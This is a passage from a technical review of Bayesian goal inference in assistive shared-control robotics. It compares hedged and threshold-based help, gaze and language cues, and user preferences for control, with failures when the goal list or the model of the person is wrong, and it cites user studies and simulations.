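Even people find it hard to identify a goal from the motion of a robot arm. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, had 12 people watch an arm replay 30 reaches that an expert had steered with a joystick. There were two to four objects on the table, and in eight reaches the expert changed target partway. The observers named the target as soon as they thought they knew it, and could revise their answer. They were right more often than wrong, but they often said they weren't sure.

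The same 12 people, all beginners, then steered the arm themselves while four methods estimated their goal. One method used only the current distance to each object. It usually identified the goal near the end of the reach, significantly later than the others. Another measured how much of a detour the path so far would be for each goal, like the better predictor that Dragan and Srinivasa used. It was generally the first to identify the goal, but it often gave high confidence to the wrong goal after a person changed target.

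Jain and Argall developed the other two methods. Both update a belief about the person's goal over time and allow a 10% chance, at each update, that the person has switched goals. One uses only distance, and the other also uses the direction of the joystick input. When people changed target, the version with both signals assigned significantly more probability to the right goal than the detour method did. When the arm also helped, people finished sooner with both signals than with distance alone.

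Allowing for a change of mind limits how confident the assistant can become, but it lets the assistant recover quickly when the person switches goals. In the two-cup example, with a 10% chance of switching before each input, the belief in the left cup can never rise above 0.924, even if every input points left. An assistant with a 0.95 threshold would therefore never act. From 0.924, two inputs to the right bring the belief in the left cup down to 0.45. An assistant that assumed a fixed goal would need ten opposite inputs to undo a lead of ten.

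Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, compared a three-axis joystick with a sip-and-puff device in 24 people without motor impairments and six people with them. Of those six, four had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Half of each group used each device. The joystick needs three control modes to cover all the robot arm's movements, while the sip-and-puff device needs six.

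Before the main tasks, Jain used a training task to find the β that best predicted each person's goals. β was higher for joystick users, whose inputs followed the direct route to the goal more consistently. A person's own β also predicted their goals significantly better than the values fitted to other people. Using one likelihood model for everyone therefore gives too little weight to some users' inputs and too much to others'.

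More control dimensions did not always make the goal easier to infer. The detour method did worse with impaired joystick users than with unimpaired ones, and Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor may make a joystick noisier than a sip-and-puff device for some people. The study had only three impaired users per device, so this explanation still needs testing, but it matters for anyone choosing an interface for its extra dimensions.

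### Adding gaze

The divergences of signals from different sources add up if the signals are independent given the goal. A push that is right 70% of the time contributes 0.339 nats, and a glance that is right 80% of the time contributes 0.832. If every push came with a fresh glance, reaching 95% accuracy would take about 2.3 pairs instead of 7.8 pushes.

Real gaze is less reliable, because a person may glance at the goal once, late, or never. When Aronson and Admoni combined gaze with joystick input, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials, later in nine, and never in the other 17. They chose 20 seconds because the help that suited both cups was generally finished by then.

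Trials with an early gaze prediction were significantly shorter than trials with the joystick alone, and people spent a smaller share of the time steering. Consistent with the theory, the arm began moving sideways earlier when gaze gave an early prediction, while its forward motion, which both cups required, was the same with or without one. But early glances were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may have another cause. For example, people may look at the cup sooner on trials that are already going well.

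Over all trials, adding gaze to the joystick made no significant difference. Gaze alone was worse than the joystick alone or the two combined, partly because errors could reinforce themselves. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. The person then watched that cup to avoid hitting it, which the program counted as further evidence that they wanted it. One participant said it was like holding "a slimy eel". Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for an initial prediction and dropping it once the joystick input distinguishes the goals.

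### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

In the gaze loop, the assistant's movement causes the signal that seems to confirm its guess. A more direct error is for the assistant to count its own movement as evidence of the person's goal. In the two-cup example, an assistant with a belief of 0.70 in the left cup would reach 0.967 after counting three of its own movements to the left, although the person had done nothing since the first push.

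Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain where the mistake comes from. Someone watching two partners who both know the goal can learn from what either of them does. An assistant that doesn't know the goal chooses its action using a belief it already has, so the action gives it no new evidence about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle this with Judea Pearl's do-operator, a notation that marks an action as an outside intervention and cuts the inferred link from the action back to its causes. What the assistant does still affects the state, and a person steers differently once the arm has moved, but the belief update includes no likelihood term for the assistant's actions. This removes the direct error but doesn't fix the gaze loop. Fixing that also requires a likelihood model in which people look at things they are trying to avoid.

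### Combining words with actions

An instruction can rule out goals before the person has moved. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much time this saves human observers in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. They showed 120 people animations of a person and a robot working together to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. Half of the observers also saw an instruction from the person at the start, such as a request to unlock the blue door. The table gives the average probability that the observers and a Bayesian model assigned to the right gem.

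| Observer | At the start | At the middle judgement | At the last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

People who had the instruction started out more confident in the right gem than the others were by the middle judgement. This advantage had almost disappeared by the end. An instruction therefore helps mainly when the assistant can use an early guess, before the person's actions make the goal obvious.

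Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied this kind of inference to an assistant that has to act. For each possible goal, their program plans what the person and the assistant would do together. It picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as fetching a key, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's sentence is as a description of some of those steps. It multiplies this by the likelihood of the person's actions, a method known as language-guided inverse planning. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, which is again hindsight optimization.

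In one household example, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives. The request doesn't include a number, so the assistant infers it from the plates and fetches three of each.

The researchers tested the method on 30 gem problems with four possible goals and 25 household problems with 6 to 12. In the gem problems, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. A blind guess would give 0.25. In the household problems, the corresponding averages were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. Plans based on only one kind of signal took 26% to 68% longer than plans based on both. The researchers wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous, so these figures don't show how often everyday requests leave a goal unclear.

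The two signals work well together because they tend to rule out different wrong goals. If a table has a red cup and a blue cup on each side, a request for "the red one" leaves two possible cups, and so does a clear joystick push to the left, but together they leave one. A second signal helps most when it distinguishes the true goal from the alternative that the first signal is slowest to rule out. For example, more joystick inputs will do little to distinguish two cups standing side by side, but one word about their colour may be enough.

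### Hesitation as a signal

Pauses can also be evidence of a person's goal. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. Participants first solved puzzles themselves, then guessed which of two targets another player was aiming for. The puzzles came in pairs that differed only in the player's action at one key step, or in how long the player thought before taking it. The analysis covered 95 participants, after five were excluded.

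The observers relied mainly on actions, but thinking time also affected their judgements, especially when the actions fit both targets. When only one target was possible to reach, they picked it 61% of the time before seeing any moves. Zhang and colleagues found that this preference had little influence once the observers had seen actions.

How much a pause reveals about a person's goal depends on how much thinking times differ between the possible goals. At the key step in the puzzle-solving task, people thought for an average of 2.8 seconds when their target was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. They averaged 5.9 seconds when the target had one good route and 6.8 seconds when it had two competing ones. If thinking times followed an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common, one pause would contribute 0.4 to 0.7 nats toward distinguishing an easy target from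 a hard one, about as much as one or two pushes in the two-cup example. It would contribute only about 0.01 nats toward distinguishing a target with one good route from a target with two.

An assistant that updates its belief only when the joystick moves ignores this evidence. But the evidence would be hard to use safely, because people also stop moving when they are tired, looking for the right control mode or waiting to see what the robot does. People also plan imperfectly, in ways that would lead to errors in a simple timing model.

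### Habits as a head start

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that inferring a goal from current behaviour is often too slow for a household robot. A robot that waits until its belief concentrates on one goal can help only with the task in progress, and if there are many possible goals, there may be no time left to act. So they say household robots also need to learn people's habits. A robot that uses the same prior for everyone at every hour can't predict from the time of day that someone will want coffee at eight, or predict the cream and sugar before the person adds them.

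In Bayesian terms, a habit is an uneven prior. Suppose a person wants to make coffee, the robot considers 20 household goals equally likely, and each action it observes adds 0.339 nats of evidence for coffee over every other goal. The robot then needs about 17 actions to reach a belief of 0.95, and the person may finish making the coffee before then. If the person makes coffee at this hour on 80% of days, about five actions are enough. If they do so on more than 95% of days, the prior already exceeds 0.95, so the robot can start before it observes any action.

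Patel and Chernova don't measure how long the belief takes to concentrate on one goal. The number of possible goals is probably a smaller problem than goals that begin with the same actions. Going from 20 goals to 200 adds only about seven actions, but taking a mug from the cupboard fits tea, coffee and soup equally well. Habits are especially useful in such cases, because a prior based on them can favour one goal even when the person's actions fit several.

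An accurate model of a person's habits lets the assistant commit sooner, but it can also cause more errors when the person wants something unusual. Suppose a person takes the left cup 90% of the time and the assistant commits once its belief in either cup reaches 0.95. It commits after 3.1 inputs on average, compared with 9.3 when both cups are equally likely beforehand. It is correct 95.6% of the time, which meets the overall target. But when the person wants the right cup, the assistant commits to the left cup in 43% of cases, compared with 3.3% under an even prior.

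Habits can also change once a robot starts to help. Some existing methods predict a person's next actions from their routine, minutes or hours ahead, without inferring a goal. Patel and Chernova tested such methods using a language model to simulate a person who adapts to the robot. Methods that had done well on fixed recordings did badly, and some created more work than they saved. Patel and Chernova's own method, which learns to anticipate goals from passive observation, did substantially better.

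### Measuring identification times

The calculations above show what determines the delay, but not how long it would be for a particular person in a particular kitchen. The robot-arm studies used tidy tables with only a few objects, and most of their participants had no motor impairment. Jain's six impaired users are the closest match to the people these systems are meant for.

A more decisive study would record people who use a joystick, head array or sip-and-puff device every day as they reach for things on their own cluttered tables and shelves. After each reach, participants would confirm which object they had wanted and whether they had changed their mind. Researchers could then report when the belief in that object rose above a given level and stayed there, and how much of the reach remained. They would need the full spread of times as well as the average, since a few very long waits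 could make an assistant unusable. They would also need results for each pair of neighbouring objects, because the closest rival determines how soon the goal can be identified.

The recordings should include reaches with and without assistance. A person may stop pushing once the arm is going the right way, or push harder when it isn't, so identification times from unassisted reaches may not apply to assisted ones. If the goal usually became clear while the hand was still getting closer to all the possible goals, an assistant could hedge until then and commit with little loss. If it became clear only in the last few centimetres, joystick input would cross a decision threshold too late to help much, and the assistant would have to rely on the person's words, their habits or a direct question.

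## What early and late help cost in direct comparisons

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues measured one such delay in a 2017 paper in which people steered a robot arm in a feeding task. One version of the assistant waited to help until its confidence reached a threshold. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold and helped only 31% of the time. If its help was continuous once it started, these averages would fit a task of about 43 seconds in which the person steered alone for the first 29. The earlier calculation gives a similar wait for a 95% threshold when the person makes one input per second and only about 60% of inputs point to the right goal.

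An assistant's long wait hurts the user only if earlier help would have been useful. To find out whether it would have been, researchers have to compare an assistant that waits with one that doesn't on the same tasks.

### Hedging and blending on the same robot arm

Javdani and colleagues had already done this in 2015 with a grasping task. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. One joystick moved the hand across the table, another moved it up and down, and a button closed it. Each person grasped each object once with hindsight optimization, which helps with all likely goals at the same time, and once with blending in the style of Dragan and Srinivasa. Half started with each system, and the researchers didn't explain how either worked.

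People finished significantly faster with the hedging assistant than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The difference in time was largest in trials that took longest with blending. This is partly to be expected, because a trial that happens to go slowly with blending will tend to show a large difference. Each system had two failed grasps.

Both systems estimated the goal in the same way, but the blending system based its confidence on the distance to the nearest object, so it gave no help at the starting position, however clearly the person had shown which object they wanted. The study therefore measures how much is lost by delaying help until the hand is near an object. An assistant that waited until it assigned one goal a high probability might have started helping sooner, so some of the advantage of hedging may come from the blending system's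 reliance on distance.

The 2017 paper extended the comparison to feeding and to the gift-wrapping task, in which a person and a robot work side by side. Overall, people reached their goals faster and gave less input with hedged help than with an assistant that first predicted a single goal. In the gift-wrapping task, they also spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often.

Results for total gift-wrapping time were mixed. One possible reason is that reducing the person's idle time shortens a joint task only if the person would otherwise finish last. If the person's part takes 60 seconds and the robot's takes 70, removing 5 seconds of waiting from the person's part makes the work more pleasant, but the task still takes 70 seconds.

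### Five helpers, 500 locked-door tasks

Simulations can compare more policies than user studies can. In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested five helpers on 500 tasks in a grid of rooms. A simulated person has to collect coloured keys and open matching doors to reach one of two to six possible goals. The helper can walk through walls, fetch keys and open doors in advance. In one example, the person needs 17 steps alone but 11 if the helper opens the blue door.

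Their own helper calculates how many steps each key or door would save under each goal, weights those savings by the probability it assigns to each goal, and chooses the key or door with the largest total. In an invented example, one door saves 6 steps for the first goal and none for the second, while another door saves 4 steps for either goal. If the two goals are equally likely, the first door saves 3 steps on average and the other saves 4, so the helper opens the other door first. It switches to the first door only if the probability it assigns to the first goal rises above 2/3.

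The table gives the average number of steps each helper saved. Without help, the person needed 40 steps on average.

| Helper | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights savings by its belief | 14.4 | 9.9 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Commits at a threshold | 14.5 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Commits after six actions | 11.4 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
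| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 13.3 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Opens the nearest door with the nearest key | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

Most of the benefit came from choosing actions that were useful across all the possible goals. A helper that did this without learning anything about the person's goal saved 10.1 steps, and tracking the goal saved another 3.6. A helper that committed to the most likely goal after six actions did slightly worse than one that never tracked the goal.

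The threshold helper did 1.7 steps worse than the belief-weighted one, but its threshold was only 0.05 above an even split, which is 0.55 with two goals and about 0.22 with six. Once it committed, it never switched goals. In the two-cup example, a single input is enough to pass 0.55, and committing at that point saves no time on average. Before committing, the helper acted as if all the goals were equally likely, rather than waiting. The result is therefore evidence against committing early and irrevocably. None of the five policies waited for stronger evidence and then committed.

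Even this low threshold was good enough with two goals, where the two helpers saved almost the same number of steps. The threshold helper saved steps in 77% of those tasks, and the belief-weighted helper in 70%. The threshold helper did worse when there were more goals. Shen and colleagues illustrate why with a layout where the route to the true goal passes close to another goal, so the helper commits to the wrong one on the way. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a similar problem with their own predictor. If the best path to a far object runs through a nearer one, the predictor gives both objects the same probability until the hand reaches the nearer one.

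Shen and colleagues then made the person take a random action some of the time. The next table gives the number of steps the person needed to finish.

| Random actions | No help | Belief-weighted help | No goal tracking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 63.6 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| 20% | 75.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| 30% | 90.6 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 69.3 |
| 40% | 112.5 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
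| 50% | 143.8 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 87.1 |

The threshold helper was slower than the one that ignored evidence about the goal at four of the five noise levels. This makes sense, because a few random steps can push the belief past a low threshold, and the helper can't recover from the mistake. With 40% random actions, however, the threshold helper was the fastest of all. Shen and colleagues write that their own method was best at every level, but their figures contradict this. The 40% result may be a fluke, since the threshold helper also finished sooner at 40% than at 30%.

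### Changing direction too often

An assistant that never commits can also waste time by following each new guess. In the two-cup example, an assistant that always moves towards the cup with more inputs so far will have to turn round at least once in 43% of cases, if the inputs continue long enough.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in a simulation where a person had to bring two of eight coloured objects together on a 10 × 10 grid, and a helper could move objects too. The helper saved no time when it took its guesses about the goal from GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Flash, because the guesses changed so often that it kept changing direction and never picked up an object before the task ended.

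MindZero trains small language models to make steadier guesses about a person's goals. The model takes the person's actions as input and lists possible goals with a probability for each. In training, it gets more reward when the observed actions are likely under the goals it lists and when those goals are plausible. An entropy bonus discourages it from putting nearly all the probability on one goal too early. Training doesn't require labels for the true goals. The helper chooses its actions by weighing all the listed goals.

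The training reward contains no penalty for premature help, but a helper that works towards the wrong goal loses time when it has to change course. Zhang and colleagues measure this with speedup, the time the task takes without help divided by the time with help, minus 1. Two models trained with MindZero achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% in the grid task. The higher figure means the task took about 20% less time.

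They also tested the method in simulated apartments, where the helper had to work out which objects the person needed, how many, and where to put them.

| Source of the helper's guesses | Speedup | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| MindZero, several goals at once | 19.1% | 16% |
| MindZero, one goal at a time | 10.3% | 9% |
| MindZero without the entropy bonus | 5.2% | 5% |
| Random goals | −2.2% | −2% |

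Tracking several possible goals instead of one nearly doubled the speedup. Overconfidence was more harmful than having only one guess, since the version without the entropy bonus did worst of the three trained models. But the version with one goal could still change its guess at every step, unlike an assistant that waits and then commits.

Twelve people from Johns Hopkins University then replaced the simulated person in four of the household tasks. The speedup was 2.6% with an untrained model, 19.7% with the same model after MindZero training, and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The last two did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). People did not try the version with one goal, so the estimate of how much premature commitment hurts performance is still based on simulated behaviour.

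### What a wrong guess costs when two parties share one arm

Helping with random goals in the apartments slowed people down by only about 2%. The helper there has its own body, so the person can keep working if it fetches the wrong plate, whereas a robot arm that moves towards the wrong cup takes the person's hand with it.

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 study lets us estimate how much worse this is. Eight students steered a robot arm towards the farther of two objects. The researchers told the robot the target in half of the tasks, and in the rest it assumed that the person wanted the nearer object until their movements brought them closer to the other one. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the interface allowed. Each student did all four kinds of task with both timid help, which never took over fully, and aggressive help, which did.

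Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer than timid help overall, with the robot wrong half the time. As mentioned earlier, aggressive help would have been faster if the robot had been wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Together, these two figures give rough values for the quantities that the two-cup example had to invent. Let G be the time that aggressive help saves when the robot is right and L the time it loses when the robot is wrong, both compared with timid help. Then

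0.5 × L − 0.5 × G = 19.4

0.16 × L = 0.84 × G

The solution is a gain of about 9 seconds and a loss of about 48 seconds. The example assumed a gain of 10 seconds and a loss of 20, so the gain is close but the loss is more than twice as large. These values raise the one-shot threshold from 0.67 to 0.84.

The next table repeats the two-cup calculation with these values. As before, each input delays the person by 1 second if the assistant only watches, and by 0.2 seconds if the assistant meanwhile moves the hand usefully.

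| Net inputs required | Belief at commitment | Seconds saved by watching only | Seconds saved by hedging while watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −9.1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | 0.845 | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.927 | −1.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.967 | −2.2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.986 | −4.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.994 | −6.2 | 5.7 |

When mistakes lose this much time, an assistant that can only watch and then commit should leave the person alone, because it loses time at every threshold. An assistant that hedges should wait for five net inputs, and it still saves 5.8 seconds because it moves usefully while it waits.

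These figures are rough estimates because they come from eight students using one unusual interface. They probably overstate the loss, because the robot in the "wrong" tasks predicted the goal only from which object was nearer, and so detected its mistake late. When Dragan and Srinivasa applied their detour-based predictor to the same recordings, it identified the right object for significantly more of each reach.

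People's pushes against the robot could also reveal a wrong guess before the predictor detected it. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest detecting this resistance by checking whether the arm's movement still matches the robot's plan. An assistant that gave way at the first sign of resistance would lose less time on a wrong guess, so it could use a lower threshold.

### Control as part of the cost

Saving time is only part of what people want from an assistant. In the same study, people tended to prefer the faster kind of help, but the correlation was 0.66, so differences in time explain less than half of the variation in preference.

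When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, aggressive help was faster for every participant. Some strongly preferred it even though it saved them little time, because they liked its precision. When the robot was wrong, timid help was faster, and some people disliked aggressive help more than the lost time would explain. When the robot was right and the task was easy, opinions were divided. The two kinds of help took about the same time, and some people chose timid help although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

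A few participants didn't realise that the aggressive robot had taken over. They moved along with it and thought it was matching their movements very well. This suggests that people mind losing control mainly when they notice the arm doing something they didn't intend. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa listed legible behaviour, meaning movement that makes the robot's intention clear, among the open challenges for shared control.

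Javdani and colleagues' grasping study shows the conflict between speed and control more clearly. Participants agreed that they could work quickly with hedged help, yet they tended to prefer blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 and hedging 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hedging), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant with ten people. The researchers had expected the opposite, since earlier studies had found that people would give up some control for speed.

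Participants felt less in control with hedged help, but they rated the two systems more similarly on whether the robot did what they wanted. One person said it was faster after some practice but seemed to have a mind of its own. Another said it moved in ways they hadn't expected.

More certainty about the goal would not necessarily have solved this. Javdani and colleagues looked at a participant who preferred blending and often pushed against the hedging assistant, despite finishing faster with its help. They calculated what the assistant would have done if it had known the true goal, and the participant's inputs sometimes opposed those movements too. The disagreement was at least partly about how to reach the object, and waiting for more certainty would only have postponed it. They therefore suggest learning each person's preferred way of moving.

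A designer can include control in the threshold calculation by asking how many seconds a person would give up to keep steering. If the answer is c, and the person loses that control whether or not the guess is right, help in the original two-cup example is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) − c = 30p − 20 − c

The threshold is then (20 + c)/30, which is 0.77 if c is 3 seconds and 0.90 if c is 7. If c is more than 10, the assistant should never take over, even when it is certain of the goal.

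The same adjustment is harder to make for hedging. A hedging assistant starts moving the hand immediately, sometimes before the person has touched the joystick, so the person gives up a little control throughout the reach. A waiting assistant leaves the person alone at first, then takes over more completely. People may well differ in which they dislike more, and none of the studies separated the two.

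Preferences can also change with practice. One participant in the grasping study disliked hedged help at first but came to prefer it slightly. Before the recorded trials, each person had to make only one practice grasp per object with each system, whereas someone might use an assistive arm for months or years.

### People who depend on the device

Students and roboticists can steer a robot arm fairly well alone, so a study of them may misjudge both sides of the comparison. Suppose the 10-second saving in the two-cup example comes from someone who takes 15 seconds to reach a cup alone and 5 with the right help. A person who steers three times as slowly would take 45 seconds alone, so help would save 40 seconds if it still brought the time down to 5.

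But recovering from wrong help may also take three times as long, which would raise the loss from 20 seconds to 60. The one-shot threshold would then fall only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.60. For someone who can't bring the arm back at all, wrong help could make the task fail. So a greater need for help doesn't by itself justify committing earlier.

People don't always want less control. Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues studied people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot to grasp objects. Dragan and Srinivasa report that these users preferred a manual mode to an autonomous one. But Erkang You and Kris Hauser had earlier found that users in a complex simulated task preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest.

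Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to how much time autonomy saved. Autonomy was much faster in You and Hauser's task, while the two modes took about equally long in Kim's. On this account, both people with spinal cord injuries and students wanted to keep control when giving it up saved them little time. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their users, tasks and interfaces.

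A 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Johannes Lee and colleagues shows how much an assistant can help someone with few other options. They built a brain–computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands, and added an AI copilot that helps infer what the user is trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the system as wearable and needing no implant. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, signals from such interfaces are often inaccurate, but everyday actions follow predictable patterns that a copilot can use.

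With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a computer cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate, according to the study's abstract as quoted in Special Education Today. The participant also used a robotic arm to move blocks, one after another, to randomly chosen places. In the two-cup calculation, doing nothing is worth 0 because the person can still reach the cup by steering, but this participant could not do the block task without the copilot.

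These results come from one person with paralysis, in what Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) calls an initial study. They strongly support giving some help to a person in this position, but because they compare having a copilot with not having one, they don't show whether that help should come early or late.

The direction of the effects probably carries over from student samples. Moving towards all the likely goals should save time for anyone whose goals lie in roughly the same direction, and wrong help should be worse when it moves the person's own arm. Researchers need to remeasure the sizes of the gains and losses, and how much people value control, with the people who will use the device.

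### A fairer test of waiting

No study described here compares a well-tuned threshold with hedged help on the same users. The grasping study's blending system waited until the hand was close, and Shen and colleagues' threshold helper committed almost at once. A better experiment would give three assistants the same goal predictor, motion planner and arm. One would watch and then commit, one would hedge throughout, and one would hedge first and commit later, the approach that does best in the two-cup example. People would also do some of the tasks without help.

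The researchers would set the threshold from practice trials, after measuring how much time correct help saves, how much time wrong help wastes and how long each further signal takes to arrive. The assistant that commits to a goal should be able to back out when the person resists. The robot's mistakes should also occur at their natural rate. Dragan and Srinivasa had good experimental reasons for making the robot wrong in half of all tasks, but doing so makes eager help look worse than it would be with a good predictor.

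The comparison should also vary the layout of the objects. Hedging should have little or no advantage over a well-tuned threshold if the hand starts directly between two objects, but a clear advantage if both objects are far ahead. If the tuned threshold does just as well in the second layout, most of hedging's advantage in earlier studies would have come from badly timed commitment by the threshold method, and designers could use a threshold, which is simpler.

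Such a study would need many more observations than the existing ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 12 people were too few to confirm a difference of 3.7 percentage points between two assistants. Judging by the reported p-value, a study would need about 60 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Recruiting that many people who use an assistive arm every day would be difficult, so researchers would probably have to record many reaches from each person in a smaller group over several weeks. Recording for that long would also show whether people who dislike early help at first still dislike it once they are used to it.

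## When the model of the person or the list of goals is wrong

An assistant's belief about the goal is sound only if the likelihood model describes how the person behaves and the true goal is in the goal set. Designers of many current systems assume the second condition holds. Genua and colleagues, for example, give their tote-emptying system a finite list of goals and assume that the operator's target is on it.

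In the two-cup example, suppose the person wants a bottle just beyond the left cup, but the assistant has only the two cups on its list. The person steers exactly as they would for the left cup, so 70% of their inputs point left. After 20 inputs, left inputs outnumber right inputs by eight on average, and a lead of eight puts the assistant's belief in the left cup at 0.999.

A higher threshold doesn't help, because the belief eventually passes every threshold. The best waiting rule saves 1.9 seconds on average when the person wants one of the cups. When they want the bottle, it always ends in wrong help, which loses 20 seconds on top of the 3.4 seconds of waiting. If more than about 7% of reaches are for something that isn't on the list, the person would be better off without the assistant.

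The belief in a goal can rise even when the person's inputs fit none of the listed goals. Suppose the person wants something behind the hand and keeps pulling the joystick back. Under the likelihood model, a person who wants the left cup pulls back 2% of the time, and one who wants the right cup 1%. Each pull doubles the odds for the left cup. Five pulls raise the belief in it to 0.97, although a person who wanted that cup would make five such pulls in a row only about three times in a billion. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which hides how badly every goal fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that uncertainty-tracking methods work out which hypothesis might be correct, not whether any of them is.

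*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) shows this failure on a real robot arm. A person wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list of possible goals contained only a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad lay next to the drawer, so the robot moved the right way at first, but its estimate of the goal gradually settled on the notepad. When the person steered towards the drawer, the robot resisted and kept control, and the arm stopped moving.

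### Mistakes that come from poor planning

The noisily rational person, like the simulated one in Shen and colleagues' noise test, makes each mistake independently, as if by a slip of the hand. Real people also make mistakes because they haven't thought far enough ahead, and they may then take many sensible-looking steps in the wrong direction before turning back.

Suppose a person in a maze wants either a yellow gem, which takes one key to reach, or a blue gem, which takes two. They pick up a key, walk four steps to a door, then walk four steps back towards the other key. If 70% of steps lead towards the person's goal, the walk to the door raises the odds that they want the yellow gem to about 30 to 1, and the four steps back only return the odds to even.

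A model of planning gives a different result. Suppose one in five people who want the blue gem forget the second key until they reach the door, and one in a hundred people who want the yellow gem turn back there. The odds at the door are then only 5 to 1 for the yellow gem, and the first step back changes them to 20 to 1 for the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this kind of reasoning into a method they call sequential inverse plan search. Their modelled person searches through possible future states up to a random limit, which averages about 38 states with the researchers' main settings. The person then carries out a promising partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is itself slightly random. It picks the next state to examine with probability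 proportional to

exp(−(cost so far + estimated remaining cost) / γ)

where a larger γ makes the search more erratic.

The program infers a goal by running this model in reverse. It keeps several hypotheses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every observation, it gives more weight to the particles that predicted it. The program extends a plan only when the person has gone beyond it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance.

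Eight people watched ten recorded paths, six of which included detours or failures, and judged which gem the traveller wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and at 0.51 with a noisily rational model's. On a path like the one in the example, the noisily rational model kept favouring the yellow gem after the traveller had turned back, because it treats undoing earlier steps as fairly likely noise.

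The researchers also compared the two models on simulated paths, some optimal and some not. The noisily rational model had an advantage because it had access to all the paths beforehand. Without that access, it failed to find a solution in most of the tasks. The table shows results three-quarters of the way through each path.

| Task (number of goals) | True goal ranked first: limited planning | True goal ranked first: noisily rational | Probability of true goal: limited planning | Probability of true goal: noisily rational |
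|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The noisily rational model picked the right goal slightly more often, but outside the taxi task the probabilities it assigned were much lower than its success rate justified. In the word task, it ranked the true goal first 96% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 0.45. An assistant that waited for a probability of 0.8 before acting would often have waited when the top-ranked goal was already correct. Part of this gap between probability and success rate probably comes from β, which the researchers set to 1.

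A model of limited planning can also be wrong. On paths recorded from five people, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task. When a simulated person judged progress in the word task more crudely than in the program's model, the program's accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The program took 0.7 seconds per step in the gem task and 6.6 in the server task. That may be fast enough for a household helper that fetches things, but not for a robot arm that must respond to every push of a joystick.

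### Reading signals into ordinary behaviour

An assistant can also be wrong about whether a person means to signal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it does more harm to treat an ordinary person as a teacher or a teacher as an ordinary person. They proved that the shared rewards always come in this order, where each pair gives the person first and the assistant second:

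(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ (pedagogic, literal) ≥ (literal, literal) ≥ (literal, pragmatic)

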